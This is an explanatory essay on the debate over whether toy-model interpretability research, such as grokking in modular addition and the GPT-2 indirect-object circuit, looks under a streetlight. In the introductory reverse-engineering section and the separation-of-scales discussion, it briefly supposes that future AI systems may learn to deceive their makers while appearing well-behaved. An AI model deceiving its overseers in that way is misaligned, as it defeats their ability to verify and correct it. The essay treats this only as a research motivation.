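# The Streetlight Critique of Toy-Model Interpretability Research

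## What the algorithmic case studies are, and what the streetlight charge says

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computation inside it. Some of its best-known successes concern toy models, small networks that researchers train only to study. Supporters of the streetlight critique argue that researchers chose these networks and tasks because they were solvable, and that the successes made networks in general look easier to understand than they are. Some add that the work drew people away from more urgent problems in AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm.

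### Weights, activations and reverse engineering

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers in it. An input, such as a sentence or an addition problem, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, adds up the products, applies a simple function (such as replacing negative values with zero) and passes the result to the next layer. The multipliers, called weights, change during training and stay fixed afterwards. The intermediate results, called activations, differ from one input to the next.

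Training starts with random weights. A program called an optimizer then adjusts them repeatedly to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. No one writes the procedure the network learns. Someone can read every weight and record every activation in the trained network and may still not know why it gives the answers it does.

In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Neel Nanda, who had worked on interpretability at Anthropic and was about to join DeepMind, compared the task to reverse engineering. A compiler turns source code that people can read into a binary file that only a machine can use, and a reverse engineer tries to recover the source from the binary. For a network, this means finding the algorithm that leads from input through intermediate results to output. Nanda wanted this mainly for safety. Future systems may behave well because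 they have the aims their makers intended or because they have learned to deceive, and it may be hard to tell which from the outside. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a network, unlike a binary, was never compiled from source code. The field therefore also has to find out whether there is a readable program to recover.

Algorithmic tasks, such as sorting a list or adding two numbers, are a natural place to try. Each has an exact rule that a person could write as a short program. The researcher can generate all the data, knows the right answer to every question, and can often test an explanation on every possible input. But the researcher can know the task's rule without knowing the network's method. A network could add by looking up each answer in a memorized table, or by a method unlike any taught in school.

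### Grokking

The most famous of these case studies began with a puzzling result in *Grokking*. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small, algorithmically generated datasets. The networks first memorized their training examples while doing no better than chance on held-out test examples. Long after training would normally have seemed finished, and with no new data, their performance on the test examples rose to perfect. They called this late generalization grokking, and found that it took more training on smaller datasets.

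Nanda told the AXRP podcast that he had no idea what was happening, but that this was "a tiny model" and he should be able to reverse engineer it. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses addition modulo 113 as its main example. This works like arithmetic on a clock with 113 positions, so 100 plus 50 goes past the top once and lands on 37 (150 minus 113).

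Their network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, but it had one layer where a large model has dozens. An embedding, effectively a lookup table, converts each of the two numbers into a list of 128 values. Four attention heads then bring information about both numbers together in one place. A block of 512 neurons, known as the MLP, processes the combination, and a final set of weights produces a score, or logit, for each of the 113 possible answers. The network's answer is the one with the highest score.

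There are only 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. Accuracy on the training pairs quickly reached 100%. On the unseen pairs it stayed low until around epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and then climbed to nearly 100%. This late climb depended on regularization, in this case weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights towards zero. Without weight decay or a substitute, the network went on memorizing.

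### The algorithm inside the network

The method Nanda found treats numbers as turns around a circle. Turning by *a* steps and then by *b* more gives a turn of *a* + *b* steps. Because 113 steps lead back to the starting point, the sum is automatically taken modulo 113. The network does this as follows, where *w* = 2πk/113 is the size of one step and the whole number *k* is called the frequency.

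1. The embedding converts *a* and *b* into cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
2. The attention heads and the neurons combine these by the identities taught in school trigonometry: cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. For each candidate answer *c*, the output weights turn the result back by *c* steps, which gives the score cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)). If *c* is correct, the turns cancel and the score is cos(0) = 1.
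4. The network does this at several frequencies and adds up the scores.

A smaller dial makes it possible to follow the numbers by hand. In addition modulo 7 with *k* = 1, one step is a seventh of a full turn, about 51.4 degrees. If *a* = 5 and *b* = 4, the ordinary sum is 9, so the right answer is 2. The embedding gives a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. The identities then give a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97 for the sum, which correspond to an angle of about 103 degrees, or two steps. The score for answer *c* is cos(2π(*a*+*b*−*c*)/7). The table gives this score for all seven answers, and shows the effect of adding a second frequency, *k* = 2.

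| Answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at *k* = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score at *k* = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62, a lead of 0.38. With two, the lead grows to 1.60, because waves of different frequencies all peak at the right answer and tend to cancel elsewhere. Extra frequencies matter more on a dial of 113 positions, where the runner-up scores above 0.998 at any single frequency. The trained network used five (*k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), a choice Nanda described as basically arbitrary.

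Even a small network can handle the sines and cosines, because the embedding needs their values at only 113 points and can store them as a table. The final step back by *c* is simple multiplication by fixed weights. The hard part, according to Nanda, is multiplying the terms for *a* by the terms for *b*. He stared at the weights for a week and a half before he saw the pattern, which looked obvious only afterwards, and he took another week or two to refine the account.

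### The tests

An elegant story about a network may be false, so the evidence matters more than the algorithm. Nanda and colleagues offered four kinds of evidence. They began with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves. Of the 56 frequencies that could appear in the embedding, only six had appreciable strength, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five. They then examined the map from neurons to scores and found that ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced it almost completely, with an error under 0.55% of its size. A weighted sum of five cosines, in exactly the form the algorithm predicts, accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores.

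The fit was looser for single neurons. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance.

The strongest evidence came from ablation, which means deleting part of a computation and measuring the change in performance. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. Reducing the neurons' activations to the ten directions halved the loss. Deleting those ten and keeping the rest raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. An explanation that only described a pattern in the activations, and not what the network used, would probably have failed these tests. Later researchers proposed rival algorithms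 for modular addition, so the result for this network may not hold for every network that learns the task.

After identifying the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues measured how well the partly trained network did using only the key frequencies, and how much worse it did on its training data without them. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorized answers and did not use those frequencies. From then until about epoch 9,400, the Fourier circuit (a circuit is a part of a network that performs one identifiable computation) grew steadily. The ordinary test loss hardly moved during this period, so nobody could have seen this from the outputs. The gradual growth led to the sudden rise in accuracy on unseen pairs, which came only afterward, as weight decay removed the memorized answers.

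This explained something that had puzzled people, and the explanation has held up. A review of the field from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes grokking as the controlled setting in which researchers have demonstrated such progress measures most completely. It also credits Varma and colleagues (2023) with explaining grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a more efficient generalizing one, and with using this idea to predict two new effects, which they then observed. But the best example is still a one-layer network doing sums, which suggests that the larger project is difficult.

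Nanda and colleagues called the study a proof of concept. They acknowledged that it had taken a lot of manual work, that a single circuit solved the task, and that their measures applied only to small networks on this one problem. They also could not predict when the jump would come. When Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised this last problem, Nanda called it "just a correct criticism".

Grokking is less specific to algorithmic tasks than it first seemed. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it in tasks with images, language and molecules, and also eliminated it in algorithmic tasks. But they had to induce it, and they reproduced only the late jump in performance. Their result is not evidence that language models use anything like the Fourier algorithm.

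### The man under the lamp

The critique takes its name from an old joke about a drunk man looking for his keys under a streetlight. When a policeman asks whether he dropped them there, the man says he lost them in the park but is searching here because this is where the light is.

Versions of the joke go back at least to the 1920s. In a related tale, the folk character Nasreddin loses a ring in a dark room and looks for it in the yard. In 1964 the philosopher Abraham Kaplan named the habit "the principle of the drunkard's search". The joke is usually told as a story about folly, but Noam Chomsky has used it to describe how science works in general, with scientists looking where the light is because they have no other choice. Much of the argument over toy models is about which reading fits.

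"Streetlight" is a convenient label for the charge against toy models, but most of the people who make it use other words. Stephen Casper, one of the main critics, writes of cherry-picking and of "toy models and tasks". Jake Mendel does use the term, but about research on large language models, in which researchers had found the days of the week arranged in order around a circle. "We should suspect a streetlight effect," Mendel wrote in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024), an essay written at the research organisation Apollo Research. A flat circle is easy to see, and researchers who knew the modular addition result were primed to look for one, so they may have missed structures with less convenient shapes. A fair reply to the point about priming is that rotation around a circle is close to the only way to represent modular addition, so circles should appear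 whether or not anyone expects them. In the same essay, Mendel also calls the advantages of toy models underrated, because a researcher can know the right answer and check a method against it.

The joke opens John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), which accuses most AI safety research of "streetlighting" without singling out interpretability. Wentworth explains this as a selection effect. A newcomer who takes on a hard problem sees after a few months that he is making no progress, and leaves. Another picks an easy problem, gets results, and keeps his enthusiasm and funding. Across a field, this leaves most people working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter. Wentworth grants that, on this model, the easy problems could happen to be the right ones. He also takes it as given that most of the field is streetlighting and leaves the detailed case to other essays,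 so his essay is more useful as an explanation of how streetlighting could happen than as evidence that it has.

### Four claims in one

Applied to algorithmic case studies, the charge bundles together four claims:

1. Researchers selected the tasks because the tasks were solvable.
2. The successes gave people too much confidence that they could understand networks in general.
3. The findings and methods do not transfer to large language models.
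4. The work misdirected effort that AI safety needed elsewhere.

Each claim can be true or false without the others, and each calls for different evidence. The selection claim is about how researchers chose their problems. Nanda's remark about the tiny model supports it in his case, though he was also trying to explain a phenomenon that nobody understood. Choosing a problem for convenience is hardly a fault on its own, and biologists choose fruit flies for the same reason. It becomes a problem when someone treats the solved cases as a fair sample of all networks.

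Whether anyone did so depends on what people believed, and a paper's cautious closing section does not settle that, since readers may conclude more than the researchers claimed. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recalls high spirits as tens of millions of dollars poured into interpretability, followed by confusion in 2024 and 2025. It reports that strategies that had worked on artificially simple AIs failed on real language models. That failure does not prove that people had been confident the strategies would transfer, since a method can fail on a larger model even if everyone had expected it to.

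Transfer is the most straightforward of the four to test, because researchers can check by looking inside language models. The essay *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* calls working out how a model does modular addition "cool", but only insofar as the insights and techniques help with higher-level reasoning. When Filan asked Nanda in 2023 how far findings from small models would hold in much larger ones, Nanda said he was confused about it and called it partly an empirical question on which there was not much data.

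The claim that effort was misdirected is the hardest to establish, because it requires guessing what the same people would otherwise have done. The charge could stand even if every toy result carried over to language models, as long as some neglected line of safety research would have achieved more. It could also fail if no toy results carried over, provided that researchers who trained on small networks later did useful work on large ones.

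## The critics' case: the tasks were chosen because they could be solved

The fullest version of the charge comes from Stephen Casper, an MIT doctoral student who wrote the *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of twelve blog posts. Casper judges interpretability as an engineer judges any tool, by whether it helps people find and fix faults in systems that matter. His sixth post, from February 2023, applies this standard to mechanistic work in AI safety and complains that researchers showcased their best examples, studied toy models and toy tasks, relied on a lot of expert labour, and had built little that an engineer would choose over existing tools.

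### Casper's argument

Casper's examples of toy work include modular addition, the detection of curves in images, and induction heads. An induction head is part of a language model that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever came after it. He didn't think any of these was especially important for AI safety, so he asked why researchers had picked them.

He wrote that the papers did not explain how the tasks were chosen. That leaves room for a form of p-hacking, the practice of running many statistical analyses and reporting only the ones that give a significant result. A team might try five tasks, make progress on one and publish only that one, and readers would never learn about the other four.

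The tasks also had solutions simple enough that a person could guess what the network was doing and then check. Researchers would not have this advantage elsewhere, because people turn to deep learning for problems where nobody can write the program, such as recognizing a pedestrian or holding a conversation. Casper argued that if a person can easily write down a mechanism that solves a practical problem, the problem never needed a neural network. He also expected dangerous failures in advanced systems to come from complicated mechanisms. As long as researchers stay with toy tasks, then, there will be a gap between what they can explain and what safety requires.

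The comparison with p-hacking only partly fits, because a p-hacked result is probably false, whereas a careful account of a hand-picked network can be entirely true even if the network is not typical. Casper more or less accepts this. He credits Nanda and colleagues with leaving little room for plausible doubt about how their network worked, and he finds the evidence in the other studies fairly compelling.

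Casper's claim that the mechanisms are easy to guess is weaker. The network's trigonometric method for addition modulo 113 was not obvious from the rule itself, and Nanda had to work it out from the weights. Casper's description fits better for the task of identifying who gave what to whom in a sentence.

Casper thinks toy work should continue but should not make up most of the field's effort. He also thinks researchers should be able to explain how an exploratory study might lead to something useful. In a May 2023 interview with Filan, he said that most interpretability research in AI safety aimed at basic understanding and that he wanted to pull it "closer toward the middle", between science and engineering.

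### Mary, John and GPT-2

Casper's most interesting target is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI had trained on ordinary text. With 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, GPT-2 small is tiny by today's standards, but it isn't a toy model, because OpenAI didn't build it to be easy to study. Casper grants this and objects to the task instead.

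The task is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The researchers generated such sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. GPT-2 small assigned a higher probability to the recipient's name than to the giver's in 99.3% of 100,000 examples.

Wang and colleagues wrote that they chose this task because it "is linguistically meaningful and admits an interpretable algorithm", so Casper was wrong that their paper gave no reason for the choice. But the second half of that reason is the one he suspected. The habit has lasted. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task in the same model because it "has the right shape", meaning that the answer is a single token (a word or piece of a word), which is easy to score, and there are earlier findings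 to compare with. That is sensible for any one study, but if every team reasons this way, the field learns more and more about one kind of sentence.

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output to find out whether GPT-2 does this. In a method they call path patching, they ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced the activations along one route with those from a sentence with three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" fell sharply, the route mattered. They first found the "name mover" heads, which attend to the recipient's name and copy it to the output. Working back from these, they found heads that stop the name movers from attending to John, and then heads that detect that John has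 appeared before. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

Some of the findings were hard to predict from the algorithm's three steps. When the researchers disabled all the name movers at once, the preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their function. They also found heads that reduce the preference for the right name, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident. Casper's argument therefore applies mainly to the algorithm, which was easy to guess, and less to how the network carries it out.

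The tests gave mixed results. With everything outside the circuit replaced by its average activation, the circuit kept 87% of the model's 3.56 logit lead for the right name over the other, but a smaller circuit without the backup heads matched the model about as well. A stricter test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and checks whether performance falls equally in both. It did for heads picked at random. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the worst case in their own circuit, they found and reported sets of heads whose removal opened a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole lead.

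Casper suggested that the circuit might be "frivolous". Earlier researchers had shown that deleting unhelpful weights can be enough to make a network perform a task. A subnetwork that performs the task in isolation is therefore weak evidence that the full network performs it the same way. The path-patching experiments address part of this worry, since they involved changing activations inside the full model and measuring the effect on its output.

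### The birthday sentence

Casper also offered a counterexample in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, and the model has to name the person Bob gives roller skates to. The names in the prompt are Alice, Bob, Charlie, Charlie and Bob. Removing every name that repeats leaves only Alice, but the right answer is Charlie. Casper found that GPT-2 small gets it right, so the model must be able to do something that the three steps do not describe.

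Wang and colleagues made their claim about sentences from their templates. Casper's sentence is not one of these, so it cannot show that the claim is wrong. It does show that they had not explained how GPT-2 identifies indirect objects in English, which is what the name of the task suggests. More worryingly, the model may use some other, more general method throughout, which merely gives the same answers as the three steps on the template sentences.

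Wang and colleagues had begun to test this. They reasoned that a model relying on repeated names should struggle if both names are repeated, so they added a short sentence that mentioned Mary again. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. This is good evidence that the model uses repetition. But with both names repeated, it still chose correctly about three times in four, even though the algorithm gives no answer for those sentences because it removes both names. *GPT-2's IOI behavior is defined where the paper's algorithm isn't*, a later blog post, makes the same observation. Casper's sentence is a harder case for the algorithm, which gives a wrong answer there rather than none.

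In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) used sentences with repeated recipients to compare the whole model with the original circuit running alone. They tested 200 prompts of each kind.

| Sentences | Whole model's lead for the right name | Circuit's lead when alone | Circuit as share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
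| Original form | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Recipient named twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Recipient named three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

A lead of 2.12 corresponds to odds of about eight to one for the right name, or a probability of 89%. Strangely, the circuit does better than the model it came from on sentences that the circuit's supposed algorithm cannot solve.

Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits. To run a circuit alone, they switch off every route outside it. The original circuit has only one route from the words of the sentence into the heads that detect repetition, and it starts at the second mention of the giver. On the new sentences, the circuit therefore detects only the giver as a repeated name, suppresses it, and gets the right answer almost every time. In the whole model, some of these heads also attend to the repeated recipient, and the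 right answer's lead shrinks.

The researchers then searched the model for circuits that handle the new sentences. These used every head from the original circuit and added connections from the extra words, so the old and new circuits shared 92% of their connections in one case and 85% in the other. This makes the more worrying possibility less likely, because the heads are real parts of how GPT-2 handles such sentences and work on a wider range of them than Wang and colleagues had tested. But the three-step description does not hold for the new sentences. Nainani and colleagues did not explain how the model arrives at Charlie, because their sentences had two names and Casper's has three.

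Even on the original templates, averages hid hard cases within an easy task. The blog post *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* reports testing GPT-2 small on all nine million sentences that fit one set of the templates. The model failed for a noticeable share of the names, and the post identifies "Lisa" as a name for which the model does not do the task at all.

### How selection distorts the picture

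The danger Casper described can arise without anyone doing bad work, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that there are 100 possible tasks, 10 easy and 90 hard, and that researchers succeed in explaining a network 90% of the time on easy tasks and 5% of the time on hard ones. If they tried all 100, they would succeed on average on 9 easy tasks and 4.5 hard ones, for a success rate of 13.5%. If nine studies in ten took an easy task instead, the expected success rate would be 81.5%.

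| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Expected successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 tasks, once each | 10 | 90 | 9 + 4.5 | 13.5% |
| 100 studies, mostly on easy tasks | 90 | 10 | 81 + 0.5 | 81.5% |

Someone who reads all 100 studies will see an 81.5% success rate, six times the true figure, even if every study is correct and every failure is published. If teams publish only their successes, the reader will see a rate of 100%.

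The distortion depends on how much harder the hard tasks are. If the success rate on hard tasks were 80%, the true overall rate would be 81% and the literature would show 89%, which would hardly mislead anyone. Similarly, fruit flies are a safe choice for biologists only to the extent that other animals work the same way. For neural networks, the success rate on hard tasks matters most, but only ten in every hundred studies in the invented literature provide evidence about it. The real figures are difficult to find out because a team that makes no progress on a task has little reason to write it up.

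One remedy is to let someone else choose the task. In his seventh post, Casper supplied two trained networks, a classifier of handwritten digits and a small transformer, and challenged researchers to recover the rule behind their labels. He admitted this was still a toy problem, but the people solving it would not have picked it, and he thought a solution would be the first of its kind.

### Wider doubts

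Charbel-Raphaël, who teaches AI safety, published a much broader attack on interpretability later in 2023. He shared Casper's suspicion about selection and wrote that researchers had studied induction heads because they were easy to study. He worried more that even the easy cases had proved hard. The indirect-object circuit explains why the model prefers Mary to John when choosing a single word, but not why it considers those two names in the first place, and he thought it would take a three-hour video to follow the whole analysis. In another project, researchers had to refine their account of a two-layer model four times before it recovered 86% of the model's performance, and they still did not expect to reach a fully understandable explanation.

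Casper's complaint that the tasks were too easy is compatible with Charbel-Raphaël's that the explanations were too hard, because a person can guess in minutes what a network might be doing but need months to establish what it actually does. If this takes months for tasks that researchers picked for their simplicity, it will presumably take longer for other tasks.

Charbel-Raphaël also objected that interpretability explains things only after the fact. Researchers observed grokking before they interpreted it, and he asked whether anyone knew of a counterexample. Varma and colleagues provided at least a partial one by predicting two effects from their account of grokking. But those predictions concerned only small networks, so they do not meet his larger demand for help in foreseeing what future AI systems will do.

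In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott argue that large AI models are so complex that researchers should not expect to understand them by working up from their smallest parts. They compare these models to the weather, which meteorologists study without following every molecule in the atmosphere. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, and if a paragraph could capture its behaviour, a far simpler model could probably have done the same work. A short explanation would have to leave out the unusual cases, where much of the danger lies.

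The complexity argument helps to explain why success on toy models might mislead. The modular addition network has a short explanation because its task has a short rule, and four lines of trigonometry could replace the network. By this argument, it is a poor guide to models that are valuable because they handle cases no short rule covers. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite a 2023 attempt by DeepMind to apply circuit methods to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (weights). After months of intensive work, the researchers found components involved in one task, but these did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. This resembles the trouble with the indirect-object circuit, which was found in a model several hundred times smaller.

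The argument supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. An explanation can be useful for safety without covering the whole model. Someone who wants to know whether a model is lying may not need to know how it parses French. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves favour a "top-down" approach, which Hendrycks helped develop, of looking for patterns of activity across many neurons. This approach also simplifies a great deal, so they evidently believe that some simplifications are safe.

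### Two replies

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied to Charbel-Raphaël that this was the wrong way to reason about new science. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before anyone understood it, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy on practical grounds. Ngo thought researchers should look for deep problems with fascinating phenomena and quick feedback from reality, and that interpretability offered these. In his view, many people in AI safety reason backwards from the outcome they want and spend too little time following up what they can investigate. But he agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability.

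This reply is a good defence of choosing tractable problems, since discoveries are easier to make where experiments give clear answers, but it gives less reason to expect those discoveries to prove useful. Electricity and astronomy are famous because they succeeded, and the curious investigations that led nowhere are not available as examples, so the reply has a selection effect too. Charbel-Raphaël objected that such reasoning "proves too much", since it could defend almost any research.

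Later in the same discussion, Ngo conceded that just collecting circuits, one for each thing a model recognizes, would not amount to much. He put more weight on general phenomena such as induction heads and superposition, the proposed storage of more features than a network has neurons. By that standard, the study of grokking is valuable because it explained a puzzling feature of how networks learn. The value of the indirect-object circuit depends on what researchers learned while tracing it, such as the existence of backup heads.

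The essay *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* addresses the complexity argument more directly. It grants that understanding an AI system down to every neuron is neither likely nor desirable, but argues that many complicated systems show what physicists call separation of scales. An engineer can work out whether a bridge will stand without knowing the arrangement of its crystals, because the small details affect the large structure only through a few quantities, such as heat and strain. Language models might be similar, with simple mechanisms like induction heads at one level, grammar at a higher one, and deception higher still. Perhaps only a couple of high-level behaviours would be active at each word, so checking them could take little effort.

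If this is right, Hendrycks's weather analogy is much weaker, since meteorology is possible only because the scales separate. But it would do little to justify work on toy models. If high-level behaviours can be studied without low-level details, then knowing the low-level details of a one-layer network may tell researchers little about deception. The essay presents its picture as a "plausible myth" and gives it less than even odds. It concludes only that some basic interpretability research is worthwhile, which Casper never denied. It is most sympathetic to the objection that progress has been too slow.

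### Who makes the hypotheses?

Casper had a more specific reason to doubt that toy successes would scale. He divided mechanistic interpretability into two steps, forming a hypothesis about what the network computes and then testing it. He told Filan that the second step was tractable, but that the first was about as hard as getting a computer to write programs, a problem computer scientists had struggled with for decades. In his view, researchers had avoided this difficulty by choosing tasks for which a person could supply the hypothesis, and on harder tasks people would run out of guesses. He concluded that automating the first step was the only kind of mechanistic work that the AI safety community should prioritize.

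Filan was less sure that the step was so hard. Someone writing a program from scratch has only a description of the task, but an interpretability researcher also has the network's weights and can see its output on any input. Even a tool that flagged suspicious parts of a network, much as a type checker flags errors in code, might help a good deal. Filan also suggested that one reason to start with toy problems is that they teach people what kinds of structure make a network understandable. Casper liked the type-checker idea but knew of few examples.

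Language models have since become good at writing programs, and researchers have used them for the first step. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025. They gave it the list of heads and other components in a known circuit and asked it to work out what each one did. In each round, the agent reviewed its results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose its next experiments. It could inspect which words a head attended to, swap activations between sentences and write its own sentences. It used about 14 tool calls per component, over four or five rounds.

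The team tested the agent on six published circuit analyses, including the indirect-object circuit, and had a second AI model judge whether its descriptions matched those of the human experts. The agent did not match them consistently, but it was competitive. Sometimes the experts looked wrong. They had labeled one head a "previous-token head", but when the researchers checked it on 150 ordinary pieces of text, the previous token received the largest share of its attention in only 42% of cases.

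This is only tentative evidence against Casper's fear that hypothesis-making would remain a human bottleneck. A simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one pass did about as well as the agent, so the ability to design experiments had not clearly helped. Claude could also recite the indirect-object circuit from memory, down to the positions of individual heads. To see how much this mattered, Haklay and colleagues mixed noise into the experimental results. Performance fell sharply only once noise exceeded 70% of the mixture, so memory cannot explain all of the success, though it may explain some of it at lower noise levels.

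The agent was also given the circuit, so it did not have to find it. It scored lower than the experts on a measure that did not depend on their descriptions. The researchers swapped the weights of pairs of heads to see which were interchangeable, then scored each grouping of heads by how well it put interchangeable ones together. For the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, the experts' grouping scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groupings averaged −0.28. On the largest circuit, 64 heads in a model with seven billion parameters, the agent averaged −0.13 and the experts' grouping scored 0.17. Stronger models have since overtaken Claude Opus 4.1, so these figures are better read as a lower limit on what agents can do.

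Barez goes further in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda from January 2026 that proposes building agents to turn an expert's question into testable hypotheses about a model's internals. If a doctor doubted a diagnosis, for instance, the agent would trace the faulty assumption, correct it inside the model and check for side effects. Barez also describes an approach he considers complementary, in which researchers train a model on large amounts of data to translate activations directly into language, without anyone first proposing a mechanism. If that worked well enough, some purposes might not require the step that Casper considered the hardest.

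Casper was right that the field would need automation, but he seems to have misjudged which step would be harder. An AI agent can now produce many plausible hypotheses, but it is still hard to tell which ones are true. Haklay and colleagues faced this problem because they needed circuits with published explanations to score the agent against, and few exist. People had already explained those circuits by hand, and Claude could sometimes guess the published explanation without running any experiments. A fair test of Casper's claim would need a mechanism that no person had managed to guess and a way to recognize the right answer when an agent found it.

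## The defenders' case: simple systems build methods, intuitions and researchers

Defenders of this work mostly concede that the tasks are easy. In a guide to open problems for people entering the field, Nanda called it "interpretability on easy mode". His case for doing it anyway amounts to three defences, each of which could hold even if the others fail. Researchers can check their methods where they know the right answer, they can see in simple cases what a learned algorithm can look like, and beginners can manage those cases as practice.

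### Checking methods against a known answer

When a method produces an explanation of a large language model, nobody has the correct explanation to compare it with. Mistakes are easier to catch on a small network with a known task, and a researcher can try out a half-finished method there without using much time or compute.

If this defence is right, methods that fail on toy models should also fail on language models, and testing on toy models should reveal faults sooner than testing elsewhere. Success on a toy model is weaker evidence than failure, since a language model may present difficulties that the toy lacks. The defence would be much weaker if the methods that did best on toy models did no better than the others on large models.

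However, as with modular addition, knowing the task's rule does not reveal the network's algorithm. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, showed in January 2026 how wide that gap can be. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list, which a beginner could program.

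For a list of two numbers, ARC could write the network by hand. It reads the numbers one at a time and has two neurons. At the end, one neuron holds the second number minus the first and the other holds the first minus the second, with negative values set to zero. Given 3 and then 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0. The output weights turn this into a score of 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so the network correctly picks the position of the 3. A trained network, also with ten parameters, does nearly the same thing and errs about once in 13,000 lists, a rate ARC worked out from the weights alone.

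| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | How far ARC understood the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Fully |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less fully |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | In part |

ARC made sense of 5 of the 16 neurons in the largest of these. One of them tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent one. ARC then used the same idea to hand-build a network that is right 99% of the time, but could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in its own design.

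These verdicts depend on a strict standard. For ARC, an explanation should let someone estimate the network's accuracy from its weights at least as precisely as they could by using the same amount of computation to test it on random examples. A second test counts coincidences. To explain the ten-parameter network, ARC had to check 14 simple facts about the weights and 4 comparisons, at one bit each, plus two near-equalities that together account for about 22 bits. The total of about 40 bits is plausibly close to what training had to get right, so little is left to explain. Checking a deeper network case by case would take exponentially more work.

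*AlgZoo* complicates both sides' arguments. Casper expected the workings of such networks to be easy to guess, but a trivial program did little to explain one with 432 parameters. The result is also a problem for defenders who want to check explanations against the truth, because they need networks whose workings are already known. Hand-written networks meet that need, though they may be tidier than trained ones. ARC concludes that the field has spent too little effort on fully understanding slightly complex models and too much on partly understanding enormous ones. Language models can easily do the small networks' tasks, so ARC considers understanding the small networks practically a prerequisite for understanding the large ones.

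### What a simple case can teach

Nanda was keenest on using toy models to investigate something confusing. His method is to find the smallest setting where the puzzle still appears, reverse-engineer the network there, guess which lessons will hold more widely, and then check them on larger models or other tasks. His study of grokking began this way. He also praised Anthropic's work on superposition, in which researchers built small networks that had to compress many inputs into a few numbers and then reconstruct them.

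Casper was less impressed by the second example. In his fifth post, *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (2023), he pointed out that researchers had been studying much the same problem under the name "entanglement" since at least 2012, and that a 2016 paper on word meanings had already used the word "superposition". His complaint about credit is fair, but it doesn't make the toy networks less useful for working out how superposition behaves.

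If this defence is right, some of what researchers learn from toy models should also appear in language models. A weaker version is that toy models need only improve researchers' intuitions. That may well be true, but it is hard to see what evidence would refute it.

Nanda proposed a good way to test whether a toy model would mislead researchers. They could train a tiny network only on patterns of names, so that "John Mary John" leads to "Mary", and compare its algorithm with the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Researchers usually build a toy model and hope that it resembles a real model, but here they already have an account of the real circuit to check it against.

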